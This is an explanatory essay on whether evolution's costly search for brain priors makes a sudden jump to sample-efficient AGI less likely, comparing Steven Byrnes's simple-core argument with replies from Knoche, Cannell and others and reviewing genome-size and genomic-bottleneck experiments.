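# Whether costly evolved priors make a sudden breakthrough to efficient AGI less likely

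## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that could learn and do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. People acquire these abilities from surprisingly little data. By the age of 12 or 13, a child has heard about 100 million words, while developers train large open language models on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The brain may run a better learning algorithm than these models, start with more built in, or both. Which explanation is right affects how suddenly efficient AGI could arrive, meaning AGI that learns without enormous amounts of data and computation.

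### The child and the language model

The usual figure for children, 100 million words by age twelve, comes from the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) start from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. That gives 24 to 84 million words over twelve years, which they round up to 100 million, so the figure errs on the high side. It also doesn't show how much children's experience varies. The amount of speech that adults address to a child can differ tenfold or more between cultures and social groups.

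Developers of open models publish the matching figure for machines. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and several smaller ones on 22 trillion. The Kimi Team used 15.5 trillion for *Kimi K2* (2025), and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Meta's Llama 4 Scout is at the top of the range, with about 40 trillion tokens of text and other media, according to a Meta figure quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so the models receive between 100,000 and 300,000 times as many words as the child. Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at three or four factors of ten for the models of 2023, but it is now above five.

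The ratio is rough. About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's tokens are synthetic, or generated by software, so the count overstates the amount of independent human writing. Children also hear words while watching and handling the things those words refer to, and these models know more law and chemistry than any 12-year-old. Researchers also disagree about what text a child-like training set should contain. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, point out that one winning BabyLM entry contained no speech directed at children.

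Models trained on about as much language as a child receives give mixed results. Bazin and colleagues find that they generally score below humans on tests of syntax, even though most of them go through their text three to ten times. Yet the best entries in the first BabyLM round outscored Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words, on the competition's own tests. Much of the data in a standard training run evidently adds nothing that those tests measure.

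### What a sudden arrival would be

Takeoff is the transition from AI of modest importance to AI far beyond human ability, and discussions of it are mostly about how long the transition takes. A discontinuity is a jump in capability far larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity, because the trend itself may be steep.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on training language models grows fourfold each year. A model trained with four times last year's computation is therefore on trend, however impressive it looks. If someone published an algorithm that improved models as much as 4,000 times more computation would, and every laboratory could adopt it within weeks, that would be a discontinuity, because the field would gain in those weeks what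 the trend delivers in about six years (4⁶ = 4,096).

In this argument, the brain serves as proof that learning from so little data is possible. It is much weaker evidence about how hard the method is to find, and the forecast of a sudden breakthrough depends on that difficulty.

### Priors, and where a learner gets them

A prior is what a learner assumes or is built to expect before it sees data. Machine-learning researchers also use the term inductive bias.

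Suppose that someone hangs weights on a spring and measures how far it stretches: 2 centimetres for 1 kilogram, 4 for 2 kilograms, 6 for 3. The task is to guess the stretch for 10 kilograms. Anyone who knows that the curve is a straight line through these points answers 20 centimetres, and could have done so after two measurements. For someone without that knowledge the three points leave the answer wide open. Take the formula

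y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

where x is the weight and y the stretch. It fits all three measurements whatever number c is, because the last term vanishes at 1, 2 and 3. At 10 kilograms it gives 20 + 504c, which is 20 if c is 0, 524 if c is 1, and −484 if c is −1. (A spring that shrinks by nearly five metres is absurd, but it takes a prior to rule that out as well.) Measurements at heavier weights would narrow the range. The straight-line prior makes them unnecessary.

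A prior helps only if it is true. Real springs stop stretching in proportion to the load when the load gets heavy, and a learner that is certain of the straight line will keep giving wrong answers for heavy loads, however much data it sees. The learner also has to get the prior from somewhere. A physics student can get this one from a textbook, but Robert Hooke had to find it by experiment in the seventeenth century.

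Evolution did that earlier work for the brain. Outer search is a slow process that shapes a learner, and inner learning is the fast learning that the shaped learner then does. Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, explains the difference with a business whose owner learns only whether the firm goes bankrupt. That single bit of feedback covers perhaps billions of decisions, and the owner cannot tell which of them mattered. Running many firms and seeing which habits are common among the survivors does work. Natural selection acts on organisms in much this way. It uses data extremely inefficiently, but it responds to real success and failure. A brain gets far richer feedback and learns within one lifetime, but it may learn to pursue the wrong thing.

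AI development has the same two layers. Researchers do most of the outer search by hand, trying designs on a small scale and keeping those that work. The inner learning is the training run that follows. Before its main run, the K2 Team used small-scale trials to choose its learning rates and mixture of training text, and it kept the Transformer, a network design from 2017, as its base.

That run produces a pretrained model, a network trained on a large body of data whose learned structure developers can reuse. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific papers. According to *K2-Horizon*, the model gets most of its knowledge and general language ability from this stage, which also takes most of the computation. Later stages start from the pretrained model and need much less computation. The K2 Team's final round of training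 on demonstrations for its largest model used 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the pre-training total. What counts as a prior therefore depends on which stage of learning one is considering, because whatever a network has learned in pre-training is a prior for what it learns next.

### Data and computation are separate costs

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to do so. Training computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per token for each parameter (adjustable number) the network uses. By this estimate, pre-training DeepSeek's larger model took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

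A learner can be good on one measure and poor on the other, because extra computation can partly replace data. Kim and colleagues measured how far this goes by training networks on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual recipe, bigger networks and more passes over the text helped only up to a point, after which the networks overfitted, fitting the training text too closely and predicting new text worse. A penalty on large parameter values, up to thirty times as strong as normal, prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks lowered the error further.

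Extrapolating to unlimited computation, they estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best one. The method improves sample efficiency but worsens compute efficiency, because each network in the average needs its own training run. The team then reduced the compute needed to run the result by training a single network to imitate eight, which kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging.

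The BabyLM organisers encountered the same trade-off. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report that entries using more computation tended to score higher in the 2024 round, even though all entries had the same data limit. Since 2025 the rules have limited entries to about ten passes over the text, partly because children do not hear the same sentences hundreds of times.

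Commercial developers have had little reason to make this trade, because for years they could collect more text. That is changing because the supply of web text grows by only about 3 percent a year, according to estimates cited by Kim and colleagues, compared with the fourfold growth in computation.

There is good evidence that the brain is sample efficient, but much weaker evidence that it is compute efficient, because nobody knows how many FLOP its activity is equivalent to. Choshen and colleagues note that, by some estimates, BabyLM entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child has available. If those estimates are right, a child may learn more from each sentence partly by doing more computation on it. An AI algorithm that copied this would relieve a shortage of data, but AGI would still take a lot of compute to train.

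### The length of a design and the price of finding it

Arguments about evolution and AI often conflate two further quantities. The first is description length, the number of bits needed to write down a program or design. A safe's ten-digit combination takes about 33 bits, fewer than a five-letter word in a text file.

Search cost is the computation or labour needed to find a program or design. For example, a thief with no clue to a ten-digit combination should expect to try about five billion others before finding the right one.

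### Two accounts of the brain's efficiency

Everyone in this debate accepts that evolution built the brain and that a newborn has both some priors and some means of learning. They disagree about how much of the brain's efficiency each explains and how hard it would be for people to reproduce that efficiency. Some researchers hold positions in between.

The compact-algorithm account is the view that the brain's efficiency comes mainly from a short, general learning algorithm that people could discover directly. This algorithm would account for most of our ability to see, speak and plan, and specialised built-in expectations would matter less. Evolution may have taken a very long time to find it by blind trial, but a researcher who understood the problem might find it with theory and experiments of ordinary size. On this view, AI lacks an idea, and once someone discovers it, AI systems could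 quickly become far more efficient on existing computers. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a position of this kind.

According to the costly-prior account, the efficiency depends mainly on priors that evolution found through a very large search. Candidates include how brain regions are wired together and the drives that direct an animal's attention to what is worth learning. The complete list might still be short enough to write down, because the search was large mainly in the number of variants that failed. AI developers who wanted the same efficiency would have to run a large search of their own or take the structure they need from pretrained models. Progress would then be more likely to come in steps, at a pace that depends on how expensive the search is and how much of the structure pretrained models already contain.

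## Two accounts of brain efficiency and what each predicts

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that a new kind of AI, built on the brain's principles, will go from obscurity to far beyond human ability within about two years. He doesn't expect this of large language models (LLMs), because he thinks they lack something the brain has.

### Byrnes's case for a simple core

His argument has six premises:

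1. People can carry out long, open-ended projects that AI systems cannot. Byrnes's example is founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no outside help. Some algorithm must be able to do this, since people do it.
2. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. They start from random settings and get their content by learning.
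3. The design is short and general. It has to fit into a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same design, without modification, invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".
4. Nobody has found this core yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. With a complete and correct theory, someone could build a simulation that sees, speaks and reasons, but the existing simulations are toys.
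5. The core needs little computation. Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU (graphics processor) would be enough for AGI at human level and human speed, even for training it from scratch. Training would take 1,000 times less computation than developers were using for LLMs in 2022.
6. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, very little research remains, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years.

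If all six hold, a small group could produce a discontinuity with hardware that tens of thousands of people and organisations already have. The AI would not need to improve its own design.

The low-compute claim depends less on the others than it seems to. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Byrnes's guess for AGI is about a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. A high-end data-centre chip performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so ten of them at full speed would need about 23 days. This fits his expectation that researchers will use around ten such chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Byrnes does not defend the estimate in the essay, but he later explained that he based it mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and only in small part on sample efficiency. A reader could therefore accept the simple core but reject the gaming GPU,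 in which case the first developer to train AGI would probably own a data centre.

Byrnes restated his case in early 2026, when Liron Shapira interviewed him for the podcast *Doom Debates*. He again offered the brain as an existence proof, since one design, barely changed since the African savanna, built all of civilisation. He was more specific about the missing piece, saying he expects ordinary reinforcement learning (learning from reward) on top of a better learning algorithm and a better model of the world. He still thinks the new kind of AI will go from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

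He used to say that LLMs would plateau, but he withdrew the word because a system can keep improving on some measures while it stays behind people on others. He now doubts that LLMs can keep building new ideas on top of new ideas for years. He imagines millions of them in a sealed box for thousands of years with no new training data, and does not think they would develop science and technology as humans did, though they might come up with an individual new concept in mathematics. LLMs could improve a great deal without disproving this newer claim, and it is harder to check because nobody can run the experiment on that scale.

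### The case from costly priors

The opposing argument also starts from the child who learns from few words, but it has only four premises:

1. Sample efficiency comes largely from priors.
2. Evolution found the brain's priors through a vast search. Each organism's life was one trial, and the search went on for hundreds of millions of years.
3. Developers who want the same efficiency must either search on a large scale themselves or borrow the priors from pretrained models.
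4. Both routes produce useful results along the way, so efficiency improves in visible steps.

Most of this argument comes from Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), which partly replies to Byrnes. The blogger Dynomight used the second premise as the title of a post, *The Real Data Wall Is Billions of Years of Evolution*.

Knoche attributes the brain's efficiency not only to inherited priors but also to what people learn in childhood, the size of the brain and model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world and then plans and practises inside it. He grants that the code to train an AGI might fit into a few hundred lines, but estimates that running it would take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer GPU. He thinks most known ways of learning more from each example use more computation on it.

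Developers who wanted drives comparable to hunger, curiosity or the wish for company could design them by hand, run an evolutionary search or train a model to supply the rewards. He thinks curiosity may be compact enough for people to rediscover, but that the drives most closely fitted to our ancestors' way of life would probably take computation to relearn.

Byrnes rejects the premise that developers must repeat evolution's search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues that AGI is unlikely to come from an automated outer search of that kind. If people can work out the learning algorithm and write it themselves, the amount of search evolution needed is a poor guide to how much they will need.

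The premise that progress will come in visible steps needs separate support, because a long search may yield nothing until it ends. A thief guessing the combination to a safe can make billions of attempts and be no closer to the money. Priors that take a long search to find lead to gradual progress only if having half of them gives a learner a good part of the benefit. Evolution offers some reason to think it does, since natural selection works by small changes and mostly keeps those that are useful at the time.

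### Short or long, cheap or costly

A design's description can be short or long, and the design can be easy or hard to find, so there are four possibilities. In the table, "cheap" means researchers could find the design with ordinary experiments in a few years. "Costly" means finding it would take decades of work by a whole field, or at least as much computation as the largest training runs.

| | Cheap to find | Costly to find |
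|---|---|---|
| Short to write down | A sudden jump, possibly from a small group and with little warning | A long wait, then a sudden jump if partial versions are useless, or gradual gains if they help; easy to copy once known |
| Long to write down | Steady gains as developers add many easy parts or networks absorb structure from data | Slow progress in steps, led by whoever can pay for the search |

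A sudden breakthrough is easiest to explain if it comes from a short design that is easy to find, but then we would need to explain why nobody has found it yet. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have been developed many years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin. These are weak precedents for AI because people have been searching hard for better AI algorithms for decades.

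His better answer is that simple things can be hard to discover. He compares the core of intelligence to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory that was still open when he wrote. Such a proof might be elegant and still take generations to find. This is a good reply, but it moves his algorithm into the top right cell. By his own account, decades of work and billions of dollars have not uncovered it, and he guesses that it may take another 5 to 25 years. The small genome and the uniform cortex are evidence that the design is short, but not that it is easy to find.

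The jump Byrnes expects therefore depends on what partial versions can do, and he thinks they will do almost nothing of interest. He argues that LLMs get useful abilities early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system has to learn from scratch and will be nearly finished by the time it outdoes LLMs at anything important. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, instead expects developers to combine an early, weak version with LLMs. He also expects them to run inefficient versions on very large clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

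People who stress evolution also tend to overlook the possibility that we inherit only a little information, but that it took evolution a lot of searching to find. They often call evolution our "pre-training", which suggests that a newborn inherits something like the contents of a pretrained network. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), objects that the genome is far too small to hold such a network's parameters. He thinks evolution more likely found good hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how fast to learn) and loss functions (the measures of error that learning tries to reduce). This is a strong objection to the idea of a large inheritance, but it doesn't rule out a small one that was hard to find.

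One of Dynomight's readers raised this possibility in a comment on the post, guessing that the algorithm for learning or intelligence takes few bits to store but is hard to find, and that the search has taken evolution a billion years. Dynomight largely agreed, but wondered whether evolution had been optimising very hard for intelligence. That doubt is reasonable, because for most of that time there were no brains, and selection was also working on immune systems, digestion and everything else that keeps an animal alive. The whole history of life is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much searching it took to find the algorithm than to an estimate of it.

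### A simple design and a gradual arrival

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length on brains and AI, believes the brain has a simple design but argues against a sudden breakthrough. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views of the brain. One treats it as a collection of specialised, largely innate mechanisms, and the other, which Cannell favours, treats it as a single general learning system.

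Cannell nevertheless expects continuity, and he explains why in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea that an AI might become vastly more intelligent within days. Cannell argues that evolution explored the possible designs for intelligence very widely and arrived at similar general solutions in distant lineages. Researchers have since explored many of the same designs faster and rediscovered the same solution, neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference (updating beliefs in proportion to evidence). If so, the simple core is already in use. A design many orders of magnitude better would have to sit in an isolated region of the design space that both evolution and researchers have missed, and each year of smooth progress makes that less likely.

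Byrnes and Cannell draw opposite conclusions from the small genetic distance between humans and chimpanzees. Byrnes thinks it shows that general intelligence doesn't need many special parts. Cannell also sees the human brain as a standard primate brain, somewhat larger and trained for longer, but he attributes the human leap to language and culture, which let knowledge build up across generations. He regards that as a one-time transition, and AI systems trained on human writing start after it.

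They also disagree about how much computation training would take. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations per second, equivalent to perhaps 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second on a GPU, and multiplies this rate by 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 32 years of learning. After allowing for the limits of computer memory and for differences in software, he estimates that training a system with human abilities would take 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure. GPT-4's training compute, about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, falls within Cannell's range.

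Cannell's best evidence is about hardware. Yudkowsky had suggested that the brain uses roughly a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell calculates that a millionfold saving would leave about one electronvolt per synaptic operation, too little for reliable computing of the ordinary, irreversible kind. This supports the view that neurons are efficient, but it is much weaker evidence that the brain's learning algorithm is close to the best possible, or that AI researchers already have it. Cannell notes that large models trained with computation comparable to that of a human lifetime use orders of magnitude more data and still capture only part of human intelligence. If the brain and these models run the same algorithm, something else must explain the difference, and size is the obvious candidate.

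A gradual arrival could also be fast. One commenter on Cannell's essay rejects a jump of four or more orders of magnitude within days, but expects AI-assisted research to bring a hundredfold improvement within six to twelve months, give or take a factor of ten. People who believe an algorithm is missing can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Knoche contrasts Byrnes with Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who also thinks current systems lack something fundamental. Bouchard concludes that AGI is not close, because nobody knows what the missing piece is.

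### The links in dispute

Neither account has won general agreement. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, finds none of the usual explanations for human sample efficiency satisfactory. The step from that efficiency to a forecast about AI depends on eight questions:

1. How much can the genome specify? Its capacity limits the length of the inherited design, whatever the design cost to find.
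2. Can a short program be very expensive to find? If it can, evidence for a simple brain is not yet evidence for an easy discovery.
3. How many times did evolution produce high intelligence independently? Repeated success would suggest that the search was easier than its duration implies.
4. Do people learn quickly because of their priors or because of a better learning rule? Byrnes needs the learning rule to do most of the work.
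5. Can computers search for learning algorithms at a price developers can pay? Cheap automated search would weaken the costly-prior account even if evolution's own search was enormous.
6. Do pretrained models already contain the priors that matter? Developers could then borrow them instead of repeating the search.
7. Does the brain's efficiency come from one decisive idea or from many parts that are useful separately? A sudden jump is much more likely with a single idea.
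8. How much work lies between the insight and a working system? Years of engineering would spread out the effect even of a single idea.

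## How much the genome can specify

Byrnes's claim that the brain's design is short rests partly on the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each base pair has four possible values and so takes 2 bits to record, so the whole sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes (MB).

Most of that DNA probably does nothing useful. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimated the functional part by comparing the genomes of pairs of mammals. Insertions and deletions build up at random in DNA that has no function. Where natural selection weeds out harmful changes, the undisturbed stretches are longer than chance would leave them. On this test 7.1 to 9.2 percent of the human genome is functional, or 220 to 286 million bases, which comes to between 55 and 72 MB. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary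 lens*, discusses a newer comparison of 240 species that puts the figure at 332 million bases or more, about 83 MB. (Some researchers have called 80 percent of the genome functional, but they counted any DNA with measurable biochemical activity, whether or not losing it would harm anyone.)

These megabytes have to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Nobody knows the brain's share, partly because the same genes work in many organs. Rands and colleagues also found that only about 69 million bases, or 17 MB, have stayed under selection in both humans and mice since the two lineages split. If human and mouse brains learn in the same way, their shared design may be closer to 17 MB. That figure could be too low, because lineages gain and lose regulatory DNA, and a new stretch may do the job of an old one.

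A list of the brain's connections would hold far more information than the genome can. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) assumes 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) each, or at least 100 trillion in all. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 37 bits, so recording where 100 trillion synapses lead would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 460 terabytes. That is 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome and more than five million times that of its functional part. Recording the strength of each synapse would take a few more bits per synapse.

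A genome can hold the full wiring of a very small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect needs 302<sup>2</sup> = 91,204 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, enough to store the table two thousand times. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

AI models also combine a huge number of connections with a short recipe. The language model Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte at one byte each, as much as 1,300 human genomes. Training code is tiny by comparison. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) prints a working program for a very small Transformer, including the instructions for loading, altering and saving its weights, in 2,030 bytes. The program depends on a large software library, and a frontier laboratory's code is much longer. In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt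 guesses that a 30-page guide could convey the simple core of modern LLMs. Thirty pages of text take up about 0.1 MB. The functional genome is therefore small compared with Kimi K2's weights, which are more than ten thousand times larger, but it is hundreds of times longer than the guide.

### Zador's argument

Since the genome cannot list the connections, Zador concludes that it must contain rules for making them. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Evolution selected the brain's rules over hundreds of millions of years and, by his count, quadrillions of individual lives. He calls the limit on what the genome can pass to the next generation the genomic bottleneck. He suspects that this limit is useful because a rule too short to record the details of one environment is more likely to work in others, much as a penalty on complexity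 keeps a neural network from overfitting.

Zador thinks these rules, rather than a clever learning algorithm, explain most of what animals do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. He thinks innate wiring also provides a scaffold for abilities that need experience. Young rats, for example, have an innate tendency to map space, and their brains begin learning a map as soon as they first explore outside the nest.

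The spider and the deer mouse show that a genome can carry detailed behaviour. They are weaker evidence about why children learn quickly, because a spider that can hunt at birth did not have to learn to hunt. Zador describes humans as outliers that spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. He also suspects that human intelligence is only a small step beyond a mouse's, since nobody has found a basic principle in the human brain that is missing from the mouse's. If so, most of evolution's search was over long before humans existed.

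Genome length is weak evidence for his view that the bottleneck is useful. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so evolution could have given us a longer one and did not. But if Rands and colleagues are right, more than 90 percent of our genome has no function. The limit is then how much functional sequence natural selection can build and maintain, and the total length of the genome tells us little about that.

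### A small network that wires a large one

Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Give every neuron in the large network a label made of binary digits. For reading handwritten digits, each label has 10 of them, and the label of an input neuron encodes its position in the image.
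2. Train the large network on the task for a short time, starting from random weights in the first round.
3. Train the small network to predict the large network's weights. It receives the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them.
4. Use the small network to generate a complete set of weights for the large one, and go back to step 2.

After training (500 rounds for the image tasks), the researchers use only the small network to generate a large network, which they test with no further training. The labels represent the molecules on a neuron's surface that help a growing fibre recognise its target.

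For deeper networks, the team blended the weights generated by the small network with those from the previous round, and phased out the old weights over the first few dozen rounds. They did this because the small network had learned nothing in the early rounds, and the weights it generated were too poor for the large network to learn from.

For handwriting, the large network has 636,010 parameters and the small networks that generate it have 1,973 in total, a 322-fold compression. The table gives the main results.

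| Task | Compression | Performance before training | Transfer to a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for a fully trained network, 10% by chance) | Pictures of clothing: slightly slower than a random start |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% fully trained, 10% by chance) | House numbers: as fast as copying every weight |
| BeamRider, a video game | 492-fold | Almost as good as the trained network | Not tested |
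| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained network | Stronger gravity: much faster than copying every weight |

The networks lost some accuracy under heavier compression. At 1,038-fold the digit reader still got 79 percent right, and at 361-fold the photograph classifier got 56 percent. Performance held up best on BeamRider, where play was still excellent at about 3,500-fold. Accuracy on digits fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights, so their arrangement mattered. But the shuffled network learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so some of the benefit came from having the right mix of large and small values.

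The most important result for sample efficiency is that, on photographs, the networks with generated weights performed better at first than a network trained from scratch but then improved at the same rate. A network can evidently have innate skill without learning rapidly, so evidence that a compact genome provides innate skill does not establish that it provides rapid learning.

The transfer tests are more encouraging. A network that began with all the weights learned from photographs needed about one pass through the house-number images, compared with about 20 from a random start. Generated weights did just as well, although they came from 92 times fewer numbers. When only the first layer was transferred, the network with generated weights reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the one with directly copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning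 slower than starting at random. Early layers detect features useful in many kinds of image, while the last layers are tied to the original categories.

In the simulated cheetah task, networks trained from random weights often collected reward through odd movements, such as tumbling or sliding on their backs, but the generated networks ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the generated networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. The directly copied networks had to unlearn their odd movements and took much longer.

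None of these compressions comes near the brain's factor of 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method should scale, because the labels for N neurons need only about log<sub>2</sub> N digits each, so the small network can grow very slowly as N increases. This sets a minimum size for such a genome, but a useful brain might need a much larger one. The experiment also reveals little about how much searching evolution needed, because the team passed what the large network had learned directly back to the small one, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

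### Whether a compact inheritance speeds up learning

A language experiment gives better evidence on learning speed. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) trained a network with 124 million weights on 4 billion tokens, then deleted the weakest fifth of its weights and reset the rest to one fixed size, keeping only each one's sign. They repeated this over six generations, until a quarter of the connections were left. They then gave a new network only that wiring and trained it on 100 million tokens, roughly what a child hears by age 10. It predicted new text better than an ordinary network trained on the same tokens, and a network with equally sparse but random wiring did worst.

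Recording which connections survived, and their signs, would take about 16 MB, which would fit in the functional genome. A larger version, cut from 417 million weights to 109 million, would need about 57 MB. After training on 100 million tokens, it roughly matched the original 124-million-weight design trained on 4 billion, 40 times as much text. Part of that gain may come from size, because Kotar and Tuckute cut this version from a larger network than the one they compared it with. Their inheritance also lists connections instead of giving a rule for making them, so it grows with the network, and a list of a brain's connections would not fit in the genome.

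*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a wiring rule in the form of a small generator, which connects copies of one module in a network that has to remember a stream of binary digits. Each added module lets the network handle a longer memory. Training the links between modules directly would add 6,400 weights for every new 80-neuron module, whereas the generator stays almost the same size. The generator therefore reduces the number of trained parameters, but the team measured efficiency per trained parameter and not per example, so the result is not evidence that the network needs less data.

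Compressing the learning rules themselves has proved harder. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, started from a method in which every synapse has its own rule for changing with the activity of the neurons it joins. They made many synapses share a few rules, hoping the network would adapt better to new conditions. The network performed poorly because the search had to find the rules and assign them to synapses at the same time. Parallel work they cite reduced the number of rules by merging similar ones, so a compact set of rules can exist even when a direct search fails to find it.

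### Room for many settings

The genome is too small to specify individual synaptic weights, but the inherited design could still be more than a single idea. If only 1 percent of the lowest estimate of the functional genome, or 0.55 MB, affects how the brain learns, it could hold 275,000 tuned numbers at 2 bytes each. These could control when each region is most changeable, which chemical signals strengthen a synapse, or what an infant finds rewarding.

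The genome might also specify how likely neurons of one type are to connect to neurons of another. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who ran an evolutionary search over these probabilities. The resulting networks could carry out basic computations and control movement without learning. If a brain had a thousand types of neuron, a full table of these probabilities would have a million entries and fit into 1 MB.

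The genome's size sets only an upper limit on the length of the design. Byrnes may be right that the core of intelligence would fit on a few pages, with the remaining megabytes going to digestion, reflexes and the shape of the hands. But the genome's size is also consistent with a core made up of a hundred thousand settings, each of which evolution had to get roughly right.

### Whether development adds information

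Some biologists object that the genome's length understates what it produces. Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, makes this case in his book *The Self-Assembling Brain*. Interviewed for TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he criticised AI researchers who infer from a one-gigabyte genome that the brain must learn everything. He said a gigabyte can yield far more information through growth. At each stage, active genes make products that change which genes become active next, and some of these steps are possible only once. The usual illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few simple rules and form complicated patterns. Hiesinger thinks the only way to find out what a genome will build is to run the whole process.

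In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The embryo's cells do the rebuilding, and as they divide they produce new kinds of cell that continue it. Much of the result comes from physics that no gene has to specify, such as how proteins fold and membranes stretch. *Constructive connectomics* proposes one way growth could guide long-distance wiring. Dividing cells form a family tree, and differences in gene activity between its branches leave gradients across the tissue that growing nerve fibres can follow.

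Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin give the standard reply in DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues' *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* (2016). They cite the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's result that a program cannot produce an object more complex than the program and its data together. An object's complexity here is the length of its shortest possible description. A short program can print a trillion digits of pi, so those digits are no more complex than the program. The wiring of a newborn brain may likewise look very complicated and still have a short description. Hiesinger is right that growth produces far more detail than the genome lists, but that detail does not lengthen the shortest description of the wiring.

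The reply must cover everything that goes into development, not just DNA. Random molecular events also affect the wiring, but evolution cannot store information in details that differ each time a brain develops. The egg supplies proteins and chemically packaged DNA, and as Mitchell and Cheney point out, the previous generation's genome directed the making of both. Physics is the largest input, but evolution did not have to search for it. Because physics is the same for every species, it cannot explain why some animals are cleverer than others.

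A developer who wanted to grow a brain on a computer would have to supply that physics, just as the 2,030-byte program needs its software library. The relevant laws are short, but simulating them molecule by molecule would take an enormous amount of computation. The objection is therefore stronger as a point about compute than about description length. Hiesinger goes further and says that the only known route to human-like intelligence is the biological one, with no shortcuts. This would constrain AI developers only if nobody could get the useful results of growth with less computation. He conceded in the interview that nobody had yet shown an artificial network evolved and grown in this way doing something that ordinary deep learning cannot. Shuvaev and colleagues skip growth altogether in their small networks and compute each connection directly from two labels.

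His argument is stronger against the researchers he was criticising. Fewer than 2,000 numbers were enough to generate a network that read digits with 94 percent accuracy before any training, so a short genome is compatible with a great deal of innate ability. Byrnes's premise that the cortex starts from random settings therefore needs support from studies of the cortex itself.

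## Why a short program can be expensive to find

Even if the core of intelligence would fit on a few pages, as Byrnes believes, those pages could be very hard to find. The difficulty depends mainly on whether a searcher can tell that a partly correct version is better than a useless one.

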